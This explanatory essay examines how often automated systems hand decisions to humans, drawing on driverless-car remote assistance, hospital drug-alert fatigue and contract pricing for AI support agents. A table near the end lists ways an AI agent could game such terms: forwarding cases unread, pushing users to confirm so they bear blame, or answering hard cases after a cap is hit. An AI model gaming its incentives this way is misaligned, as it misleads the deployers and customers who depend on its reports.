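When a driverless car is unsure what to do, it has no driver to take over, but it can send a question to a *remote assistant*, a worker who looks through its cameras and gives it advice. The car remains in control of the driving, which is why the DMV doesn't treat the assistant as a driver. These clarifying questions are now one of the most important ways automated cars stop for a human.

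Remote help happens far more often than disengagement. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Cruise's workers stepped in to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt, by then its chief executive, replied that the cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Four years earlier, the company had reported one disengagement every 12,221 miles. These figures measure different things in different years, so they don't contradict each other. But the official disengagement figure was a very poor guide to how much human help the service needed.

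Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. To turn this into a rate of requests, we would need to know how long each request takes. If assistants were busy half the time and a request took 30 seconds, the average car would ask for help about 1.4 times an hour. If a request took five minutes, it would ask about once every seven hours. The county authority wanted companies to report their staffing ratios and the number of remote interventions every month, but the California DMV declined to require this for now.

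A low average can also hide what happens when many cars need help at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed.

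Waymo later disclosed more to the state's utilities regulator. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the figures:

- Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.
- They stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of almost two stalls per car.
- In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to collect it.

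Some of these stalls did serious harm. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents involving automated cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

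Each request for confirmation may have been sensible by itself. On an ordinary day, a confirmation takes a few seconds of an assistant's time, a small burden compared with the harm of a crash. The mistake, which Wang and Rachev warn against, was to treat that burden as fixed even though every car could meet the same problem at once.

An example with invented figures shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each meet six dark signals an hour and request help at one in four, making 1,200 requests an hour. If 15 assistants each take a minute per request, they can answer only 900. The backlog grows until about 200 cars are stuck, each waiting about 13 minutes. It stops growing only because stuck cars don't reach new signals. If the cars requested help at one signal in six instead, they would make at most 800 requests an hour, and the assistants could keep up.

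So a modest drop in how often the cars request confirmation can almost eliminate the queue, and Waymo has made a similar change. It said it had set up the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when it was a smaller service, and it now gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". The extra information could improve the cars' decisions, as the catalogue check did for the headphone agent, whereas lowering the confidence they need to cross without confirmation would only make them faster. Waymo's account doesn't separate the two, and the company has a commercial reason to prefer fewer requests, because assistants cost money and the fleet is growing. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know how often an assistant had told a car not to cross.

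The power cut can also be used to test the new reporting rules, which were not yet in force. The California State Assembly uses it as an example of immobilisation. But if the rules don't count a car that waits for advice and then drives on, as San Francisco feared, Waymo would have had to report at most about 64 of the 1,593 stalls. The record would include the ambulance crew's 40 minutes only if someone had to collect the car in front of the ambulance or drive it away.

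Waymo already reports stalls in more detail to the utilities regulator, but it claims confidentiality for how long they last and where they happen. San Francisco therefore can't compare the locations with those of its fire stations or bus routes. The city argues that it needs this information to plan for an earthquake, when many more cars could stop at once and block evacuation routes.

### When the system switches off just before a crash

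A stop can also keep a crash out of the statistics. If a system gives up control one second before an impact, the company could truthfully say that a human was driving. The federal road safety agency examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or roadworks vehicles, and found that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than a second before the impact. That is too late for a driver to do much, whatever the reason the system switched off.

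Federal reporting rules largely remove the problem. Since 2021, companies have had to report a crash that meets the other conditions if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the system was to blame. If a driver took over calmly and caused a crash 25 seconds later, the company would still have to report it. All the doubtful cases therefore go into the record, and blame is left to an investigation.

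This matters even when a stop is needless, because the stop itself can lead to a crash. In October 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai, a self-driving company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its system shutting down. The system had shut down because a diagnostic check mistook a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. California's new rules use the federal reporting format and will keep it even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

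A buyer of office software can use the same idea. Suppose a retailer's AI support agent promises a refund that the policy forbids, then hands the conversation to a worker, who closes it. The vendor's record shows a successful handoff. The retailer will find the agent's mistake if it traces every complaint through the whole conversation, not just to whoever spoke last.

### What to ask about a published rate

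If a vendor tells the headphone retailer that its agent hands only 4% of conversations to a human, down by half from last year, the retailer should find out who decided which stops counted. It can ask for a log of every stop, including those the vendor excluded, with its reasons, and have two of its own staff separately sort 100 of the excluded stops. If they often disagree with the vendor or with each other, the definition is too loose for comparing rates, let alone setting payments.

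It should then ask what kinds of conversation the rate covers. The vendor's 4% might come from customers who mostly want to know where their order is:

| | Handed over | Vendor's other customers | Retailer in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 1% | 90% of conversations | 30% of conversations |
| Everything else | 31% | 10% of conversations | 70% of conversations |
| Overall rate | | 4% | 22% |

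A retailer that planned its staffing around 4% would have less than a fifth of the workers it needed. To check last year's improvement, it should apply both years' rates by question type to the same mix of questions.

The number of events behind a rate also matters, particularly for serious mistakes. If a vendor found no missed stops in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If the count fell from six events to three, the true rate may not have fallen.

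The retailer also needs to know what happened to stops that the count leaves out, such as ignored questions, refusals and transfers that no worker picked up. The agent may also have consulted the vendor's own staff, as a driverless car consults a remote assistant, without reporting a handoff. The retailer should ask for the longest waits on the vendor's worst day as well as the average wait, because a fault in a popular product could send many customers to the agent with the same difficult question in one afternoon.

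## Finding and removing needless stops: the record of clinical alerts

Once a retailer has an accurate log of its agent's stops, it can look for needless ones. Hospitals have spent years looking for needless alerts in prescribing software, which interrupts clinicians so often that they dismiss most of its warnings. Their experience shows why needless stops build up and how a buyer can remove them without losing the useful ones.

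### How a drug alert reaches a prescriber

When a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who takes a blood thinner, the prescribing software checks the antibiotic against each of the patient's other medicines in a *knowledge base*, a list of known drug interactions that hospitals often buy from a specialist company. Each interaction has a severity level, and if the level is high enough, a message interrupts the order. These messages explain the interaction and its possible effects, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. They often also recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug.

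The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. The company that compiles the knowledge base, the software vendor and the hospital can all add alerts, but only the hospital's staff spend time dealing with them.

### Why most warnings about a rare danger are false

Suppose doctors write 10,000 orders, of which 20 are dangerous. A rule catches 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones:

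| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 998 | 1,016 |
| No alert | 2 | 8,982 | 8,984 |

Only about 1 alert in 56 is correct, so a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would be right 98% of the time. Catching all 20 dangerous orders would barely raise the share of correct alerts, while halving the false alarms would raise it from 1.8% to 3.5%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the rule could wrongly flag only about 1 safe order in 550.

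An alert that is usually wrong is still worth having if it prevents more harm on average than the interruption costs, which is the same test as the cost threshold for an agent. If a dangerous order does $5,000 of harm and doctors heed every correct warning, the average alert prevents about $89 of harm. The benefit is smaller in practice because doctors ignore some correct warnings, and false alarms may make them ignore more.

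A narrower rule can therefore prevent more harm even though it catches fewer dangerous orders. Suppose it catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the safe orders. It then fires 115 times, compared with 1,016 for the broad rule, and 13% of its alerts are correct. The broad rule prevents more harm only if doctors heed its correct alerts at least 83% as often as they heed the narrow rule's.

Some alarms are usually wrong and still miss most of the cases they are meant to catch. Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital record systems, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of the stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. A lower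 alert threshold would have caught more cases but caused more false alarms, so the hospital needed a better model. Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. A hospital would still need to repeat the test on its own patients to know whether the new version works well enough.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

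A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* describes a Canadian system that showed 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98%. Even when alerts warned of "very severe" drug interactions, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

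Clinicians are often right to override alerts. In a study of 157,000 alerts at outpatient practices around Boston, clinicians overrode 52%, and 53% of those overrides were appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* cites a 2017 analysis in which physicians overrode 68% of interaction alerts, 62% of them appropriately. In both cases, clinicians inappropriately overrode about a quarter of all alerts.

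The teaching hospital's figures are much more reassuring. Pharmacists there checked some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. They may have contacted the doctor only if the patient needed something different, whereas a reviewer can call an override inappropriate because it departs from a guideline. None of these figures shows how many patients were harmed. Most inappropriate overrides probably hurt nobody, but Ancker and colleagues note that researchers have linked some to serious injuries and deaths.

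A high override rate therefore doesn't show that clinicians are careless. Under the broad rule in the example, a doctor with perfect judgement would override 98% of the alerts.

### Tired clinicians or bad alerts

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many alerts that they stop paying attention and dismiss the good ones with the bad. The rival explanation is that clinicians consider the alerts and rightly reject most of them. Removing bad alerts should make clinicians follow more of the good ones if fatigue is the main problem; otherwise, it will save time but change few decisions.

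Ancker and colleagues looked for signs of fatigue in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. They were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. Drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, perhaps because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them overall.

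These results are consistent with fatigue, but also with good judgement. A clinician who decides in March that a patient doesn't need a test will often have the same reason to skip it in June. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeat reminders when they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. Responses to six new reminders didn't steadily decline either, except for one about flu vaccines, which probably became less relevant as the season went on. Van der Sijs and colleagues also found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

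If extra alerts do cause the 30% drop, rules that each look harmless can do damage together. Suppose each visit involves one order. Replacing the narrow rule with the broad one would add 901 alerts per 10,000 visits and make clinicians about 3% less likely to heed an alert, but the broad rule would still prevent more harm. If the hospital broadened ten such rules, each for a different danger, clinicians would be about 27% less likely to heed an alert, and the ten broad rules would prevent less harm than the ten narrow ones.

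Other evidence suggests that clinicians respond well to good alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024, with no lasting decline. They evidently considered the patient's history, accepting 96% of alerts when the patient had no record of taking such a painkiller before and 40% when the patient did.

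An alert's design also affects how clinicians respond to it. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomised trial of two alerts that recommended beta-blockers, a type of heart drug. Clinicians engaged with 66 of 106 carefully designed alerts but only 17 of 59 commercial ones. They prescribed the drug after 15 of the carefully designed alerts and none of the commercial ones. These numbers are small, but alert fatigue alone can't easily explain the difference.

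A hospital that removes irrelevant alerts can easily mistake the lower override rate for a recovery from alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate for alerts fell from 93% to 86% after it stopped showing them irrelevant ones. Suppose pharmacists had accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts. If the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still accept 70, and the override rate would fall to 86% without anyone paying more attention. A better test would be to leave one useful alert unchanged and measure whether clinicians follow it more often after the others are removed.

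### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the excess

Ridgely and Greenberg, in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), blame excess alerts partly on vendors' fear of being sued. Vendors' lawyers warned them that a patient harmed by a drug interaction missing from the list might sue, so vendors included far too many. Some contracts also barred hospitals from changing the severity levels. Doctors therefore got more warnings than they could read, and the software recorded every one they ignored.

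There are good reasons to doubt that lawsuits are the main cause. Ridgely and Greenberg themselves found "practically no case law on the subject". Vendors also used contracts to pass much of the risk to hospitals. In 2009, Koppel and Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses that protected vendors even when their products may have contributed to a patient's injury. A vendor with such a clause should face little legal risk from removing a weak alert.

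But even a slight fear of liability is enough to make a vendor keep an alert that costs it almost nothing. Suppose that removing an alert creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $1 million claim against the vendor. Keeping the alert then saves the vendor an expected $1 a year. If the alert fires 5,000 times a year and takes 10 seconds to dismiss, it uses about 14 hours of clinicians' time, which costs the vendor's customers roughly $1,400 at $100 an hour. The banks in Takáts's model send too many reports for much the same reason.

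Some evidence helps to separate the fear of lawsuits from the low cost of alerts:

- If American malpractice law were the main cause, other countries should have much less of a problem. But the Canadian system had a 98% override rate, and the Hungarian paper calls excessive alerts a key problem. This evidence is weak, because hospitals abroad may use American software, as the Canadian one did.
- Patients can sue hospitals too, yet some hospitals have removed large numbers of alerts. Unlike vendors, hospitals pay for the time that alerts take.
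- A short list of interactions backed by experts should make it legally safer for vendors to drop the rest. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* cites one with just 15 high-severity interactions, but high override rates have persisted.

Fear of lawsuits probably helps explain why vendors add alerts, but a better explanation for why they add so many is that the alerts interrupt other people. Protecting vendors from lawsuits would therefore probably not be enough to make them remove weak alerts.

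### An alert that a drug company paid for

A vendor can also make money from an alert. The law firm Dorsey (2020) explains that Practice Fusion, which made software for patient records, earned its income from drug advertising instead of software sales. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Dorsey notes that Practice Fusion's pain alerts were inconsistent with federal health guidelines.

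Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million. The payment included about $26 million in criminal penalties and also settled civil claims, including allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts. Drug companies allegedly chose the guidelines behind the alerts, decided when they would appear, and sometimes drafted the wording.

A hospital that judged alerts by their override rates might have kept this one, because each doctor who followed its advice would have lowered the rate. To find such an alert, a hospital has to ask who paid for it and compare its advice with independent guidelines. The settlement required Practice Fusion to get an independent organisation's approval before using any sponsored alert. Buyers of AI agents may need a similar check if an agent can pause a task to recommend a product whose maker has paid the vendor.

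### Removing weak alerts

A hospital can start with a log of every alert, showing when it fired, who saw it, what they did and any reason they gave. Some needless alerts come from simple faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that was meant for hospital admissions but also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. At the teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of them. This was partly because the software checked for interactions over too long a period, so it could presumably warn about two drugs that a patient took one after the other.

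The hospital should then rank the remaining alerts by the harm they prevent per interruption. The override rate is a poor substitute, as these invented figures for one year show:

| Alert | Times fired | Orders rightly changed | Harm prevented per change | Harm prevented per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe interaction | 200 | 10 (5%) | $5,000 | $250 |
| Broad interaction rule | 10,000 | 20 (0.2%) | $5,000 | $10 |
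| Repeat of a warning already overridden | 6,000 | 1 (0.02%) | $5,000 | 83 cents |
| Reminder to update the record | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | $20 | $1 |

If an interruption costs $2, the hospital should keep the two interaction alerts and stop the repeats and the reminder from interrupting. That would remove about half of the interruptions and save $20,000, while adding at most $9,000 of harm. Ranking alerts by override rate would instead keep the reminder and remove the broad rule, even though that rule prevents $100,000 of harm a year. Narrowing the broad rule could be better than keeping it unchanged.

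The retailer can rank its handoffs the same way, by how much harm the agent would cause on average if it answered each kind of question itself.

Turning a weak alert into an on-screen note that doesn't interrupt anyone may be almost the same as deleting it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped a faulty prescription 96.9% of the time, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. Prescribers presumably had little choice when an alert was mandatory, so the 96.9% doesn't show that they agreed with it.

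Several hospitals have achieved or identified large cuts:

- Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a programme called Clickbusters, which *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes as a ten-step process. Staff reviewed the data and clinical evidence for each alert, discussed improvements with the people affected, and tested the changes before adopting them. In two rounds they reviewed 84 alerts, and the number of alerts fired each week fell by over 70,000, or about 15%.
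- A children's hospital in Tennessee cut interruptive interaction alerts by 40%, partly by using patients' own data to filter them, according to *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*.
- *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* estimates that 14 refinements and the removal of four alerts would eliminate 32% of the irrelevant alerts at the hospital it examined.

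These figures count alerts, not patients, so they don't show that the cuts were safe. A hospital can check by letting a silenced alert keep running in the background and having a pharmacist review a sample of the orders it would have flagged. If 1.8% of those orders are dangerous, as with the broad rule, a sample of 200 has a 97% chance of including at least one dangerous order. The hospital should repeat the review regularly, because new drugs and guidelines can change which alerts are useful.

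An AI agent needs a more cautious version of this test, because once a retailer removes a handoff, no person checks the answer. The retailer can keep sending these cases to workers for a few weeks while the agent records the answer it would have given. If the workers find that at least 85% of those answers are right, the retailer can let the agent answer such questions itself.

### Graded alerts in Nairobi

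Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, designed its alerts to interrupt as little as possible. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. A green tick means the tool found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. A red alert signals a possible danger, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

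Finding the right thresholds took a lot of testing. Early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, because they required more detail than the clinics normally recorded, so Penda relaxed that rule. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate. It also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another. Clinicians needed the green tick too, because without it they waited in case a warning was about to appear.

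Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it in the background for the rest without showing them alerts. It compared the share of visits in each group that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were having little effect. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

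Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the reviewers saw only the notes and a clinician could clear a red alert by writing more. OpenAI also funded the study and helped to analyse it. The colours were an informative but far from perfect guide to treatment errors, which reviewers found in 68% of visits that ended in red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. Many green visits were therefore missed stops in the reviewers' opinion, though the reviewers often disagreed with each other.

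A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics for 14 days to measure whether they got better. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. A researcher on the trial says in the same report that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

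Clinicians in the trial also ignored some good alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified only 28% of the time. The trial added no new incentives to follow the advice, so good alerts may not be enough without the kind of coaching Penda used in the earlier study.

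An alert can also be correct without being useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told Michigan Public that the advice is seldom wrong but helps her only about half the time. She also said a yellow alert prompted her to listen to a baby's heart, and she heard signs of a defect she would otherwise have missed. Yellow alerts don't force clinicians to stop, but they can still prevent serious harm if clinicians trust them enough to check.

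### What American regulators reward

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which tools are exempt. A drug-interaction warning can be exempt if it is meant for a health professional who can check the reasons behind it and decide independently. An alarm for sepsis or a stroke can't be exempt, because a clinician who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to check.

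The exemption rewards vendors for explaining their alerts. FDA recommends that software show the patient information behind its advice, point out missing data and describe how the vendor tested the software. It also advises vendors to put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader. Following these recommendations would make many alerts quicker to judge.

But none of the four legal criteria for the exemption concerns how often an alert fires or is wrong. A vendor could qualify with a rule like the one that is wrong 98% of the time, as long as each alert came with an explanation. The exemption also depends on leaving the decision to a professional, which gives vendors a reason to include a human check whether or not it makes patients safer. Carmakers have a similar reason to require drivers to watch the road.

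The FDA has also faced pressure to regulate less. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics said the 2022 version held back new tools with unnecessary conditions. The exemption still doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. An AI agent that gave a patient the same interaction warning would count as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some lower-risk products.

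## Writing terms that reward the right rate

The FDA's exemption sets no limit on how often an alert can fire, and few other rules limit how often an agent can stop for a human. A buyer that wants the right rate has to write it into the contract. The headphone retailer pays its vendor $1 for a resolution and nothing for a handoff, so the vendor earns the most if its agent never stops. The most direct fix is to pay for handoffs as well.

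### Pricing a handoff

Let E be the fee for a handoff. If the agent answers, the vendor still earns F × (p + s(1 − p)) on average, where F is the fee per resolution, s is the share of wrong answers it bills and p is the agent's chance of being right. The vendor gains from a handoff whenever E is larger than that. To make the vendor switch at the retailer's threshold of 85%, the retailer sets the two equal at p = 0.85:

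E = $1 × (0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15) = $0.94.

If audits cut the billed share of wrong answers from 60% to 10%, answering becomes less profitable and the handoff fee can fall to $1 × (0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15), or about 87 cents. Turned round, the formula gives the vendor's threshold for any fee:

(E/F − s) / (1 − s).

If E equals $1, the threshold is 100%. The vendor then earns a certain dollar from a handoff and slightly less, on average, from any answer that might be wrong, so it gains by handing over even the order queries that its agent gets right 99% of the time. (Fin's Procedure handoffs earn the full fee, but the deployer decides in advance when they happen.)

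The retailer makes the right choice on all four of its kinds of question if the vendor's threshold is between 80% and 95%. Fairly small errors can push it outside that range:

| | Vendor's threshold at 94 cents, 60% of wrong answers billed | Vendor's threshold at 86.5 cents, 10% billed |
|---|---|---|
| Every estimate is correct | 85% | 85% |
| Fee is 5 cents too low | 72.5% | 79% |
| Fee is 5 cents too high | 97.5% | 91% |
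| Vendor bills 20 points more of its wrong answers than expected | 70% | 81% |
| Handing over saves the vendor 5 cents of computing | 97.5% | 91% |
| Each wrong answer costs the vendor $1 in lost business | 96% | 93% |

Without audits, every error in the table leads to a wrong choice. When the retailer audits, only the low fee does, and that choice is off by less than a point. A retailer should therefore audit first and set the fee afterwards.

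The fee should also be lower if wrong answers already cost the vendor money. At the 85% threshold, the correct fee falls by 15 cents for each dollar the vendor loses per wrong answer, whether through lost business or liability. If each wrong answer costs the vendor $2, the fee should drop from 94 cents to 64 cents.

### A stronger incentive

A correct handoff fee points the vendor in the right direction without pushing it very hard. These are the retailer's 1,000 January questions again:

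| | Agent uses the 85% threshold | Agent answers everything | Agent hands over everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the retailer and its customers, before the vendor's fee | $3,320 | $6,020 | $6,000 |
| Vendor's income with no handoff fee, 60% of wrong answers billed | $544 | $940 | $0 |
| With a 94-cent handoff fee, 60% billed | $967 | $940 | $940 |
| With an 86.5-cent handoff fee, 10% billed | $925 | $865 | $865 |
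| With $1.25 per conversation, less 10% of the costs | $918 | $648 | $650 |

With the 94-cent fee, a vendor that sets the wrong threshold costs the retailer and its customers about $2,700 but loses only $27 itself, which it would hardly notice. The catalogue check is worth $380 on 100 headphone questions but would earn the vendor only $3.80.

Under the contract in the last row, the retailer pays $1.25 for every conversation, however it ends, and charges the vendor a tenth of both costs, which is 60 cents for each handoff and $4 for each wrong answer. The vendor then prefers a handoff when 60 cents is less than $4 × (1 − p), which again means when p is below 85%. The size of the share doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies both sides, but it does affect how much money the vendor has at stake. At 10%, the catalogue check is worth $38 to the vendor, and 5 cents of saved computing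 moves the threshold by only about one point.

Both charges are necessary. If the vendor paid for human time but not for wrong answers, it would have even more reason never to stop. If it paid only for wrong answers, it would hand every case to a human. The contract also has to drop the resolution fee, because adding the same two charges to a fee of $1 per resolution gives a threshold of about 64%.

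The difficulty is counting the wrong answers. Suppose staff check one answer in 20 and charge the vendor $80 for each error they find, which averages $4 per wrong answer. With the right threshold, January has about 15 wrong answers, so the sample would find none in nearly half of such months. The two companies should settle the charge over a year, because a monthly charge would depend largely on luck. A vendor would also want a higher fee for months with harder questions, or separate fees for each kind of question.

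### What each term can and can't fix

Each of the terms a buyer might ask for leaves a different opening:

| Term | What it corrects | How someone could game it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff fee | The income the vendor loses on a handoff | The agent passes on cases unread | Workers who receive the cases |
| Audits with clawback | Payment for wrong answers | The vendor removes obvious errors and leaves hidden ones | The deployer's staff or an outside auditor |
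| Charge for human time | Needless handoffs | The agent guesses, or the deployer inflates the time | Both companies, from helpdesk records |
| Set liability share | Missed stops | The agent asks users to confirm so that they take the blame | The deployer, from complaints and audits |
| Cap on interruptions | Floods of handoffs or alerts | The agent answers hard cases once it reaches the cap, or stops in ways the cap leaves out | Anyone with a complete log of stops |
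| Guaranteed route to a human | Customers trapped with the agent | The agent asks extra questions before a transfer, or transfers to an empty queue | Employees posing as customers |

Handoffs are much easier to check than answers, because a worker sees every one. The retailer could pay the handoff fee only if the agent passes on its draft answer and says which fact it was unsure about. But the retailer shouldn't pay only for handoffs that prove necessary. Four in five handoffs of headphone questions are needless in hindsight, so the vendor would earn an average of 17 cents per handoff and go back to answering all of those questions.

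A fixed price for human time is safer than a charge by the minute, because a retailer that bills the vendor for actual minutes has less reason to run its helpdesk efficiently.

A cap is the crudest of these terms. Capping stops at the retailer's November rate of 20% would have cost the retailer and its customers $500 in January. A cap makes more sense where the main harm from a stop is lost attention, as with hospital alerts. Even there, a separate limit for each kind of alert would do less damage than a single limit on all alerts, since one badly written rule can use up the single limit and leave no room for useful warnings.

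A guaranteed route to a human helps customers who know something has gone wrong. A customer who believes a wrong answer won't ask for a human, so the guarantee has to come with audits.

### Zendesk's fee for any solved issue

In November 2026, Zendesk introduced Zendesk Unlimited, a plan with no seat fees that charges for solved problems no matter who solves them. Tutova reports that it charges from $0.99 for a "conversational outcome", an eligible customer issue that an AI, a human or both resolve through a Zendesk conversation. Back-office tasks cost from $0.15. Customers set an "Outcome Budget", and Zendesk evaluates each outcome for quality and completeness.

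Zendesk earns nothing from a handoff under its older plan, but under the new one it earns the full fee if the worker solves the problem. If workers solved every case, every handoff would earn the full fee, and Zendesk would gain from handing a case over whenever its agent had any doubt. Zendesk would also save on computing, and it wouldn't pay the worker.

In practice, some customers will give up in the queue or hear an answer they don't accept. The expected handoff fee is $0.99 multiplied by the share of handed-over cases that count as resolved. If Zendesk still bills for 10% of wrong answers after its checks, a share of 86.5% would produce exactly the retailer's threshold. Any share from 82% to 95.5% would lead to the right choice on all four kinds of question. So the plan could come close to the right rate, but only by accident, and whether it did would depend partly on the retailer's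 staffing. If long queues made more customers give up, Zendesk would have more reason to let the agent answer.

The retailer pays all the labour costs and then pays Zendesk a fee for the problems its workers solve. In January, with the right threshold and workers who solve everything, it would pay Zendesk about $976. About $446 of that would be for problems solved by its own workers, on top of the $2,700 it paid them. The older plan would cost about $804 plus seat fees, so the new one is cheaper if the retailer's seats cost more than about $170 a month in total.

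Zendesk also has reasons to keep handoffs low. It advertises that customers can automate up to 84% of service requests, and its chief executive told Tutova that AI resolves 80% to 90% of interactions at the most advanced customers. It is unclear which incentive will be stronger, because the plan is still in early access and there are no figures comparing handoff rates under the two plans. Before joining, a buyer should ask which issues are eligible, whether a case that a worker closes must stay inactive for 72 hours before it counts, whether a returning customer cancels the charge, and who settles disputed evaluations.

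### Fines that match the damage

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a contract called OutcomeShare for companies whose employees supervise AI agents. The AI provider and the employee each receive a share of the value of work that passes an independent check. If an audit finds a defect in work the employee approved, the employee pays a fine equal to the damage divided by the chance of the audit finding the defect. If a defect does $400 of damage and audits find one in four, the fine is $1,600, and the employee pays an average of $400 per defect.

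They simulated the scheme on software repairs. Language models played the employees as well as the coding agents. Some employees had instructions to keep the agent working, as if the company rewarded heavy use of AI, and others to get a correct result cheaply. The weekly results were:

| | Correct deliveries | Defective deliveries | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees keep the agent working, deliver everything | 9.8 | 15.6 | −$5,429 |
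| Employees aim for cheap, correct results, deliver everything | 38.3 | 61.3 | −$14,746 |
| The same work under OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 | $275 |

Compared with delivering all of the same work, OutcomeShare removed 95% of the defects and 49% of the correct deliveries. The work itself didn't improve, because Xu and colleagues applied their rule to finished work, which an employee delivers only if the expected bonus is larger than the expected fine. They also assumed that the employee gets a well-calibrated signal of whether the work is correct, which the tests of implicit thresholds showed is the hard part. Even with that assumption, the range of uncertainty around the company's profit included losses.

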